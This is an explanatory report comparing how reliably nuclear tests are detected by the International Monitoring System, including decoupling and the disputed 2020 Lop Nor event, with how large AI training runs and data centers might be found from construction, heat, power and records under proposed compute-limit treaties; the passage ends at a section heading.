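# Can Large AI Training Runs Be Detected as Reliably as Nuclear Tests?

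## What physical traces do a nuclear test and a training run leave?

States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945. They tested mostly in the open air at first, and mostly underground after a 1963 treaty barred the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing anywhere else. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would ban all nuclear tests. It has never entered into force, but a worldwide sensor network, the International Monitoring System, already collects the data that would expose a violation.

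A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model or improves an existing one. No treaty limits training runs, but several groups have drafted treaties that would cap the computation a single run may use, usually because they fear that much more capable AI systems would escape human control. Such a cap is of little use unless violations can be detected. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call for detection that is early enough to give warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and reliable enough that a violation would very probably be found.

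### Detection, identification, attribution and false alarms

A signature is a physical or documentary trace by which an outsider can notice an activity, such as a tremor, a warm roof or a customs form. The terms for what the outsider then learns come from test-ban monitoring, and the National Academies' *Glossary of Key Terms from the 2010 CTBT NIE* reproduces their definitions from a US intelligence estimate. Detection means establishing that something of interest happened at a particular place. Identification means establishing that it was an explosion, and characterization that the explosion was nuclear. Attribution means naming the state or group responsible. The threshold is the smallest yield (the energy of the explosion, in kilotons of TNT) at which the monitoring system detects a statistically significant share of events. "High confidence" means detecting at least 90% of events above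 the threshold.

For AI, detection means finding a data center. Identification, which here includes characterization, means showing that the data center holds AI chips and that the chips are training a model rather than running a finished one to answer customers' requests (inference). Attribution means naming the company or government behind it. The detection threshold is the smallest facility that a method finds with a stated probability.

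Each of these steps needs its own kind of evidence, so a monitor can succeed at one and fail at the next. After North Korea's test of May 2009, seismic stations recorded signals that looked like an explosion, but no station detected radioactive material from it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test*, American supporters of the test ban might argue that the seismic signals alone would lead to calls for an on-site inspection, while opponents might argue that only radioactive material proves a nuclear explosion. Attribution was not in doubt, because North Korea had announced the test.

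The unknowns are different for data centers. The location and owner of a famous site are public, but a photograph of its roof does not show which program its chips are running. In other cases, the owner can be identified even though the site has not been detected. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that records can trace most AI chips to the company that owns them without showing which building they are in.

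A false alarm is a harmless event that the monitor mistakes for a violation, and the number of false alarms depends largely on how many harmless lookalikes there are. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter from a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, counts about 7,500 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above and about 59,000 of magnitude 3 or above. A method that mistook 1% of them for explosions would produce 75 false alarms a year at the higher magnitude and 590 at the lower, not counting mine blasts. To catch smaller tests, a monitor therefore has to get better at telling events apart, not just use more sensitive instruments. Data centers have lookalikes too. A steady ten-megawatt load on the power grid could come from AI chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills draw power in much the same way.

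### What happens in the explosion

A nuclear device releases its energy within a millionth of a second. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, also from the Office of Technology Assessment, describes what happens next in an underground test. The temperature reaches as much as 100 million degrees Celsius, and a shock wave moves outward. Within tens of milliseconds, the metal canister and the nearest rock have vaporized, and the hot gas pushes out a cavity that reaches full size in a few tenths of a second. Farther away, the shock weakens until it only squeezes the rock instead of crushing it. It then travels through the Earth as seismic waves, as an earthquake's waves do. Hours or days later, the roof of the cavity may collapse, and if the collapse reaches the surface, the ground sinks into a crater.

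Fission also makes radioactive atoms. Most end up in the melted rock at the bottom of the cavity, though gas can escape through fractures or the emplacement hole. Explosions in the air or under water produce other signals. The National Academy of Sciences' *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002) lists light and other electromagnetic radiation, infrasound (sound too low-pitched to hear) and underwater sound, in addition to seismic waves and radioactive material. To test in secret, a state has to keep all of these signals low enough to escape detection and identification, or at least to leave doubt about who was responsible.

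Several of these signals travel a long way. Seismic waves pass through the Earth and wind carries the gas, so a sensor in another country can record them without being aimed at the test site.

### What happens in the training run

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model performs well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as solving science problems or writing code. Both stages consist of arithmetic, and a run's size is usually measured by its total number of operations, or FLOP.

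The arithmetic in a large training run requires a large computer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists the leading system of March 2025 as Colossus, a data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 AI chips, hardware worth about $7 billion, and a power requirement of 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. A fast network connects the chips because they work on the same model and have to exchange results repeatedly during the run. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, which is removed from the building by chillers and, at larger sites, rows of cooling towers.

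How long a run takes follows from one formula:

duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can perform, according to its manufacturer. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The H100 is no longer the fastest chip, but analysts still measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents.

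A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization takes about 29 days. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and dividing 10^26 by that gives 2.5 million seconds. At 50% utilization the same run takes 23 days. With a tenth of the chips it takes most of a year, and with a hundredth about eight years. An H100 works about twice as fast on lower-precision 8-bit numbers, which could roughly halve the 29 days.

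Two honest people could also give different computation totals for the same model, depending on what they count. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts pretraining at 90 to 99% of all training computation when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning and for generating artificial training data, which rules often leave out.

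### The same energy, released slowly

If the 100,000 chips and their cooling draw 140 megawatts, then 29 days of running uses about 97 gigawatt-hours, or 3.5 × 10^14 joules. A kiloton of TNT is 4.184 × 10^12 joules, so the run uses as much energy as an 84-kiloton explosion releases, more than five times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The power draw is the least certain input. Colossus works out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, while Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. At those rates, the run's energy use would be equivalent to between 60 and 90 kilotons.

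Measured by energy, a large training run is at least as large an event as a large weapons test. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* gives a rule of thumb that burial depth in feet equals 400 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. By that rule, testers in Nevada would have buried an 84-kiloton device about 1,750 feet down, more than half a kilometer.

The bomb releases its energy much faster than the data center does. Spread over a full microsecond, 84 kilotons comes to 3.5 × 10^20 watts, about 2.5 trillion times the power of the data center. Rock cannot absorb energy at that rate without breaking, and the breaking starts the waves that distant stations record. The data center releases the same energy as heat into the air or cooling water over four weeks. This warms the surroundings, but nothing reaches a sensor a thousand kilometers away. Detecting the training run requires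 looking at the site itself, or at the wires and paperwork that lead to it.

### How large a run would a monitor have to find?

The traces that monitors would need to detect from a training run depend on where a treaty sets its compute limit, and published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with three other drafts from 2025. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ban at 10^25. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would set it at 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25, as would Anthony Aguirre.

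The table shows the hardware each of these totals would require, assuming, as in the worked example, H100 chips running for 29 days at 40% utilization and 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| Size of run | Limit that starts at this size | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | 10 | 14 kW |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
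| 10^25 FLOP | Ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues); license (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | No new limit (already banned by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues; license needed under Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre) | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | Ban (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 1,000,000 | 1.4 GW |

Enforcing the loosest ban would mean looking for a facility that uses as much power as a large power station produces, while enforcing the strictest would mean finding one a hundredth the size of the example, below the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellite searches work reliably. An evader could also use fewer chips over a longer time. About 80 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year. To address this, Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored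 facilities. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold.

Two of the drafts limit computing speed as well as total computation. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits of 10^19 FLOP per second for Miotti and colleagues and 10^20 for Aguirre, equal to the peak speed of some 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A speed limit is easier to translate into hardware because it doesn't require guessing how long a run would last. It can also take effect much sooner than a limit on the total, since a machine with a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilization, would take about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

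Laws already use similar numbers for milder purposes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and that an American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26. It also cites an earlier draft treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil that proposed regulatory thresholds as low as 10^21.

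Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the threshold of their ban. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower their threshold to 10^25, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A ban at 10^27 would not have affected most of the Claude models released that year. The 10^26 run in the worked example is, if anything, on the large side.

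### The traces of a run

The first traces of a training run appear long before it starts. Wasil and colleagues list customs data and large financial transactions among the records that could reveal chip purchases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests also using documents from the suppliers of the many other specialized parts in data centers. Once construction begins, satellites can photograph the building, cooling equipment and power connection.

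Once the chips are running, the site draws electricity, which grid data or nearby meters could register, and gives off heat, which infrared cameras could detect from above. Power use and network traffic inside the data center also vary with the work the chips are doing, and those patterns might distinguish training from inference. At every stage, some people know about the project and may talk.

Most of these traces come from the data center, which exists before the run begins and after it ends. Wasil and colleagues treat an unauthorized data center and an unauthorized run as separate violations because a developer could carry out a forbidden run in a known data center. The run itself leaves little behind. A nuclear test leaves a pocket of radioactive rock that drillers can sample afterward, whereas when training finishes, the chips are reused for other jobs and the new model is a file that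 fits on a few disks.

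## How reliably is a nuclear test detected, and what does hiding one take?

The International Monitoring System (IMS), run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, is nearly complete. In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities in operation out of a planned 337 (321 stations and 16 laboratories). Some of the delay is political. The CTBTO (2025) credits political agreements with recent progress in states that had previously made little or none.

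### Four kinds of sensor

The CTBTO describes four types of sensor. Fifty primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations send theirs when analysts want to examine an event the primary stations have detected. Eleven hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans, and sixty infrasound stations listen for explosions in the air. Eighty radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and forty of these are also meant to detect radioactive xenon gas.

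Much of what outsiders know about the network's performance comes from *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by the US National Research Council. Across most of the oceans, the network can detect underwater explosions smaller than one ton of TNT. Particles from a one-kiloton explosion in the open air have about a 97% chance of reaching at least one station within 14 days. A state that wanted to test in secret would therefore go underground, where rock holds back most of the debris and monitors have to rely mainly on seismometers.

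The CTBTO issues automatic lists of events one, four and six hours after the signals arrive. Human analysts then review them, which took about ten days in 2012 and should take about two once the treaty is in force. The CTBTO only detects and locates events. Member states decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion, and they can add data from their own sensors. The United States has a better network than the IMS, according to the National Research Council, but most of its results are secret and so of limited use in a public dispute.

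### From yield to magnitude

Seismologists rate an underground explosion by its body-wave magnitude, written mb, which they calculate from the waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit less means ground motion ten times weaker. For well-buried explosions in hard rock at the old Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, at Lop Nor in western China and in northern India, the National Research Council gives this relation:

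mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a one-kiloton test has a magnitude of 4.45. The logarithm of 0.1 is −1, so a 0.1-kiloton (100-ton) test has a magnitude of 3.70.

The second result is probably too high. The factor of 0.75 comes from past tests of more than about a kiloton, in which testers buried larger devices deeper. Explosions of different sizes at the same depth follow a factor of 1.0. Testers are unlikely to bury a very small device as close to the surface as the 0.75 factor implies, so the committee uses 1.0 for anything below magnitude 4. With that factor, 100 tons produces a magnitude of 3.45.

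The rock under Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock under Lop Nor, so the constant is 4.05 instead of 4.45. A one-kiloton test in Nevada therefore looks from a distance like a test of about 400 tons at Lop Nor.

### The smallest test that the network finds

The National Research Council expressed the network's sensitivity as explosive yields, based on the 38 primary seismic stations that were sending data in late 2007. An event counts as detected here if at least three stations record it, which is enough to locate it.

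| Region | Chance of detection | Magnitude | Yield where rock carries waves well | Yield where rock absorbs them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 90% | 3.8 | 220 tons | 560 tons |
| Asia, Europe, North Africa | 90% | 3.4 | 90 tons | 220 tons |
| Asia, Europe, North Africa | 10% | 3.0 | 35 tons | 90 tons |

The rock under most of Russia, all of North Korea and large parts of China carries seismic waves well, while the rock under Iran and much of Turkey carries them less well. A one-kiloton test at Lop Nor would move the ground about eleven times as much as the smallest event that the network detects there 90% of the time. Stations within about 1,600 kilometers of a test can detect even smaller events. With those stations, the committee puts the detection threshold near magnitude 2.8, or 20 tons, and near 2.2, or 5 tons, at closely watched test sites.

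The CTBTO itself makes a more modest claim, putting the IMS's capability at about 500 tons, close to the worst figure in the table. Its first statement in February 2026 applied that figure to detecting nuclear tests, while its second applied it to the harder task of identifying events consistent with one.

Earthquake records from western China also suggest some caution. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, examined more than 5,000 events that the CTBTO's analysts listed between 2003 and 2025 in a region that includes Lop Nor. Small earthquakes should outnumber large ones by a steady ratio, but the list has too few below about magnitude 4.0, so the analysts were missing real events. An explosion of roughly 250 to 350 tons would produce a magnitude of 4.0. Part of the shortfall may date from the early years, when the network had far fewer stations.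 Even so, 90 tons looks like an optimistic estimate of the smallest explosion that routine processing would have caught in this region, though half a kiloton looks like a safe one.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction. This produces mainly P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground along their direction of travel and reach a station first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S-waves (which shake the ground sideways and travel about 60% as fast as P-waves) and strong waves along the Earth's surface.

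At long distances, analysts tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing body-wave magnitude with surface-wave magnitude. A shallow earthquake has larger surface waves than an explosion with the same body waves. This method fails for small events because their surface waves are lost in background noise. Closer in, analysts compare the strength of P-waves and S-waves at high frequencies, and the National Research Council reports that this works over broad regions for explosions of only a few tons. One or two nearby stations can be enough, so identifying a small explosion does not necessarily require a stronger signal than locating it. The exceptions are places such as the Middle East, where the rock weakens S-waves more than P-waves. Analysts can also use depth, since an event more than ten kilometers down is very unlikely to be an explosion.

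Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, compared P-waves and S-type waves from all six North Korean nuclear tests with those from six aftershocks. The two groups were at least 20 standard deviations apart. They caution that the result applies to aftershocks of these tests and does not carry over directly to ordinary earthquakes in the area.

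Like an aftershock, the collapse of a test cavity's roof can be mistaken for a nuclear test. Seismologists widely regard a magnitude-4.6 event that followed the September 2017 test as such a collapse. *Properties of three seismic events in September 2017* (2017) reconstructs the direction in which the rock moved and expresses it as a number near 1 for an explosion and near −1 for a collapse. The test scored 0.85 and the event after it scored −0.92. A third event that month, of magnitude 3.4, was mostly slippage along a fault.

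The CTBTO publishes a list of events after removing those that look like earthquakes. Its rule for surface waves, the older long-distance method, came close to removing North Korea's tests of 2006 and 2009, and it adopted a new rule in 2010.

### What xenon adds

Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but only radioactive material can confirm that the explosion was nuclear. Mines in the United States set off about 30 blasts of more than 50 tons every day, according to the National Research Council, and a few each month reach a kiloton.

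Xenon is the most useful radioactive material for detecting an underground test because it reacts with almost nothing and is therefore hard to contain. It can escape at the moment of the explosion or seep up through cracks over weeks and months. Fission produces several radioactive forms of xenon, which monitors can detect for days to weeks afterward. The main one, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity every five days. Reactors and factories for medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts compare the proportions of the different forms to distinguish a test from these sources. The proportions also give a rough date for the explosion. Analysts then use weather models to trace the air back toward its source, but this locates the explosion far less precisely than seismic waves do. Even with these checks, other sources cause a few alarms in the highest category each year.

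The National Research Council cites a calculation for a one-kiloton underground test and 39 stations that monitor for xenon. If a tenth of the xenon escapes at once, the average chance that a station detects it within 14 days is about 88%. That any gas escapes is a large assumption, however. The council's committee found that xenon may be detectable away from the site in at least half of tests near one kiloton or larger. A monitor who requires radioactive proof therefore has much worse odds of identifying a test than one who will act on seismic evidence.

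### North Korea's six tests

The IMS detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, as the CTBTO noted in its first statement of February 2026. The first test was the hardest to detect, with a yield that American officials put below one kiloton.

The IMS's seismic stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, but its xenon stations detected only two. After the first test, in October 2006, American aircraft collected radioactive debris within days, and a station in Yellowknife, in northern Canada, detected xenon about two weeks later. The test of May 2009 was larger, but no station found any radioactive trace of it. In 2013, a station in Takasaki, Japan, detected xenon 55 days after the explosion. The IMS could not confidently link any xenon to the two tests of 2016 or the one of 2017.

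North Korea announced these tests and made no known attempt to muffle them. They are therefore good evidence of how well the network detects an ordinary test, but very little evidence of how well it would detect one that a state was trying to hide.

### Staying below the threshold

The National Research Council calculates that an evader who wants a 90% chance of escaping detection must keep the yield to about a third of what monitors would have a 90% chance of detecting. At Lop Nor, for instance, the evader would have to cut the yield from 90 tons to 35, which is less than a four-hundredth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

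The chance of escaping detection also falls with every test. If a state has a 90% chance of hiding each test, its chance of hiding two is 81%, three 73%, and ten only 35%. Nuclear powers have usually needed several tests before they trusted a new weapon. A state that needed just one, perhaps to confirm that a repair had worked or that its first bomb design would go off, might accept the risk.

For explosions larger than this, the committee takes only two methods of concealment seriously: muffling the explosion in a cavity and hiding it among mine blasts. It dismisses several others, including waiting for an earthquake to drown out the signal. Such an earthquake might take years to come, the tester would then have very little time to react, and modern instruments could still separate the two signals.

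### Muffling the explosion

Decoupling means detonating the device in a cavity large enough that the pressure on the walls doesn't permanently damage the rock. The walls flex and spring back instead of melting or being crushed. Most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas in the cavity, to as much as 100 times atmospheric pressure, and the seismic waves are weaker by an amount called the decoupling factor.

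The best evidence that a cavity can muffle a nuclear explosion comes from two American tests in a salt dome in Mississippi. The first, Salmon, was a 5.3-kiloton explosion in direct contact with the salt, and it left a cavity with a radius of about 17 meters. In 1966 the United States set off the second, the 0.38-kiloton Sterling, inside that cavity. Sterling's seismic waves were about 72 times weaker than those of an ordinary explosion of the same size, according to the National Research Council. Calculations before the test had predicted a factor of 125. Later analysis suggests that even a larger cavity would not have raised the factor much above 70.

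Dividing the ground motion by 70 lowers the magnitude by log10(70), or 1.85. A fully decoupled one-kiloton test in rock like that at Lop Nor would therefore have this magnitude:

4.45 − 1.85 = 2.60

That is the same as an ordinary explosion of about 14 tons. The committee reaches a slightly lower figure, 2.4, using Soviet data from Azgir, Kazakhstan. Both values are far below 3.4, the level at which the primary IMS stations reliably detect events in Asia. They are also below the 2.8 that the committee gives for stations within 1,600 kilometers, but above the 2.2 for closely watched test sites. The international network could therefore miss a perfectly decoupled one-kiloton explosion if it relied on seismic evidence alone.

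### Building the cavity

Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton test takes a cavity with a radius of about 20 meters, while the National Research Council uses 25 meters for salt at a depth of one kilometer. Those radii give volumes of 34,000 to 65,000 cubic meters, or 13 to 26 Olympic swimming pools. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield.

Salt is the easiest material to hollow out because engineers can dissolve it with fresh water and pump out the brine. Each cubic meter of salt takes about seven cubic meters of water, so a one-kiloton cavity requires between 240,000 and 460,000 cubic meters. The tester has to obtain that water and dispose of the brine without attracting attention. The tester then has to replace the remaining brine with air, since an explosion in a brine-filled cavity would shake the ground at full strength. Companies that store oil and gas in such cavities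 rarely empty them, for fear that they will collapse. No country is known to have tested a nuclear device in a cavity made this way.

The cavity also has to be at the right depth. Air-filled cavities in salt tend to become unstable below about 900 to 1,300 meters, and radioactive gas may escape from shallow ones.

Many of the countries that might want to hide a test lack suitable salt deposits. The National Research Council finds no thick deposits at the Russian, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani test sites, and none known anywhere in North Korea. Past nuclear explosions left some cavities that could be reused, but the explosion that creates a cavity must be 14 to 20 times as large as any the cavity can later hide. Soviet explosions left eight cavities that could fully muffle a kiloton or more. All eight are in what is now Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, and seismologists know where they are.

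Elsewhere the evader has to dig in hard rock, which costs more and leaves a pile of rubble to hide. A cavity in hard rock also muffles the explosion less. The largest reductions measured in hard rock, using chemical explosives, are factors of about 20 to 40. The committee advises monitors to assume a factor of no more than 40, and thinks a careful evader would count on only 10 to 20 and keep the explosion below 500 tons.

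### When the yield is larger than planned

A cavity fully muffles explosions only up to a certain yield, and the muffling drops sharply above it. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity at Azgir with an average diameter of 74 meters. The cavity had about half as much space per kiloton as the Sterling test, which had about 51,000 cubic meters, and its decoupling factor was only 12 to 15. Computer models that correctly reproduce Sterling predict a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, so a tester who relied on them would have greatly overestimated the muffling.

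Suppose a state builds a cavity for one kiloton and the device produces two. If the factor drops to 13, as at Azgir, the magnitude becomes 4.45 + log10(2) − log10(13), or about 3.6, instead of the 2.6 the tester expected. The ground motion is ten times as strong as planned, and the IMS would probably detect it anywhere in Asia. This estimate is rough because it rests on two explosions in salt. But states often test a device to find out what it will yield, and those with little experience would be the most likely to guess wrong.

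Sources disagree about how visible the Azgir test was. Kitov writes that decoupling hid it from seismic observers outside the Soviet Union. The National Research Council reports that many stations in Europe and Asia, and some as far away as Canada, recorded the test, and it gives the magnitude as 4.06. The Council's account is much more specific, and a magnitude of about 4 is hard to reconcile with a hidden test.

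### When the gas escapes

Decoupling makes leaks more likely. Testers' techniques for containing gas depend on the explosion melting and compressing the nearby rock, but a decoupled explosion leaves the rock as it was, with the gas under pressure behind it. Salt can close its own cracks, but hard rock cannot, and large masses of hard rock nearly always contain faults and joints. Long, tunnel-like cavities are easier to dig than spherical ones, but they have more wall area for the same volume, so they intersect more cracks.

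Kitov agrees on this point. He thinks a cavity could feasibly hide the seismic waves from a one-kiloton explosion, but he expects radioactive leaks to reveal the test in hard rock and thinks full containment is possible only in thick salt. The same few places therefore offer an evader the best chance of avoiding both seismic detection and leaks. Earthquakes are rare in most of these places, so even a weak tremor there would look suspicious.

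### How much could an evader hide?

Some specialists have proposed that large cavities could hide tests of much more than one kiloton, but most agree that decoupling is impractical above ten kilotons. They disagree about the range in between, where the National Research Council's seismologists call decoupling factors of 50 to 100 "not credible" for the countries that most concern the United States.

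One of their arguments is that decoupling weakens slow vibrations much more than fast ones. For a one-kiloton test, the reduction falls from a factor of 70 to about 30 at 15 vibrations per second and to 10 at 25. Nearby stations often record vibrations of up to 20 per second in most of Russia, in all of North Korea and near the Chinese and Indian test sites. They have also detected very small explosions, including chemical ones of one or two tons at a distance of 300 kilometers in northeastern China.

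According to a National Academies summary, an evader in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below one kiloton, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of detection by the IMS at 10% or less. Multiplying 35 tons by 70 gives a higher limit of about 2.5 kilotons, but the stricter one assumes that analysts also use nearby stations. A state with salt deposits, experience and luck could probably hide a test of about one or two kilotons, or a few hundred tons without the salt.

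A mine provides some cover for a small nuclear test, because digging is expected there and large blasts shake the ground. But miners fire many small charges in rapid sequence, which breaks rock well and produces weak seismic waves, so a single nuclear explosion stands out. One study found that a nuclear explosion hidden in a mine blast should not exceed a tenth of the blast's total yield. The largest routine mine blasts reach a magnitude of about 3.9, equivalent to a single explosion of 200 to 600 tons, which would limit the hidden nuclear yield to 20 to 60 tons. The evader could also decouple the device by detonating it in a cavity, but would then face all the problems of a cavity in a place that seismologists already watch closely.

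The National Research Council repeats an earlier committee's judgment that Russia and China could learn something useful from small hidden tests but would add little to the threat they already pose. Countries new to testing are less likely to hide a test successfully, and such tests would not let them master weapons more advanced than those they could build without testing.

### Yields too small to register

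The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small, but no monitoring network can fully verify that ban from a distance. The smallest are hydronuclear tests, in which conventional explosives compress a small amount of plutonium or uranium and the nuclear reaction adds almost no energy. The United States has used the term for yields below two kilograms of TNT, and Russia for yields up to 100 kilograms. Such a test inside a strong steel vessel underground would probably be undetectable from a distance, and even inspectors stationed at the site might struggle to tell it from a permitted experiment.

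The United States carried out 46 of these tests during a pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, and Russian experts have reported about 90 Soviet ones up to 1990. The National Research Council could not say whether Russia had continued them at its Arctic test site. It also found no significant advantage in testing below one ton, which is the main reason many supporters of the ban tolerate the gap.

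### The event of June 22, 2020

A test with a yield between one ton and a few hundred tons might be useful to an experienced nuclear power and still leave only a faint signal. A dispute over an alleged test of this kind began on February 6, 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020, and hiding it by decoupling (Piotrowski 2026, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*).

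The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the same day that the IMS had detected no event on the alleged date with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, rejected the accusation on February 11 and cited Floyd's statement in support, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese institute JIIA, reports that China also accused the United States of inventing a pretext for resuming its own tests.

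On February 17, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the event occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a remote seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded the signal.

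Floyd then issued a second statement, which gave China less support than the first. The IMS had detected two very small events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and the CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence from this data alone. The coordinates it published are about 60 kilometers apart.

If the American figure of 2.75 is a body-wave magnitude, the formula gives a yield of about 20 tons for an ordinary explosion in the rock at Lop Nor with the factor of 1.0, or 5 tons with 0.75. If the explosion was decoupled, the yield was larger. Lop Nor has no thick salt, so a decoupling factor of 10 to 40 is more plausible than 70, and 20 tons becomes 200 to 800 tons. This fits Floyd's first statement, which refers to reports of tests "in the hundreds of tonnes". The American account is therefore physically possible, but a small earthquake or a mine blast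 could produce the same magnitude.

Kitov searched the IMS data for other events in the area. His method looks for faint copies of a known earlier event's waveform, which can reveal signals about ten times smaller than standard processing finds. He found 30 events from June 21 to 23, 12 of them on June 22. The CTBTO's reviewed list had only one for the same period, which he considers too strong to be the alleged test. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 GMT, which suggests mining and other industry. The alleged test also falls within those hours. No analyst has reviewed these detections, and they don't rule out a Chinese test. They do show that a monitor has to eliminate many harmless events of this size, so a single weak tremor is little evidence of a test.

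An inspection could have provided more evidence. The treaty would allow inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometers if 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's executive council agreed, and the National Research Council expects that they would have a good chance of finding radioactive gas at the surface within about 150 days of a one-kiloton test. But negotiations for a complete ban broke down over inspections in 1963, and the current treaty will allow them only once it enters into force, which still requires nine more ratifications. The United States made its accusation public more than five and a half years after the alleged test.

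American officials have since met privately with China about its growing arsenal, amid doubts about its compliance with the test ban, according to a September Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On September 30 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes the experiment as imitating a decoupled test, the type for which seismologists have the least data.

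## Can a frontier data center be found from its construction, heat and power supply?

No organization monitors the whole world for new data centers as the CTBTO does for nuclear tests. The nearest public equivalent is a catalog from Epoch AI, which covered 96 large AI data centers by December 2026. Epoch AI's staff estimate each site's power and computing capacity from satellite images and public records. Intelligence agencies have better cameras and other sources but rarely publish what they find, so this catalog is the best guide to what an outsider can learn.

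### Finding the site

The search usually starts with a tip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts among its leads. Epoch's researchers, for example, first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. They knew only that some were in Madison County, so they looked through satellite images of the area until they saw a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. The researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of a Meta data center in an Ohio business park.

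Permits can reveal a data center's exact address. Data centers normally have diesel generators in case the grid fails, and because these pollute the air, American owners usually need a permit for them. The permit documents give the number and capacity of the generators and sometimes include blueprints, but they may not name the real owner. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes developers who hide behind holding companies for as long as they can (Meta used one called Wildcat LLC). It adds that planned data centers, unlike planned power plants, do not appear in any public queue. In other countries, analysts may find no permits online.

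From directly above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by three kinds of equipment outside the building. Cooling units are boxes or towers with fans on top. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls. A substation lowers the voltage of power from the grid. In the United States it looks like a gray yard full of metal boxes and cables, but in China it is often inside its own building. Any one of these could belong to another business, so identifying a data center depends on finding them together.

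### From fans to chips

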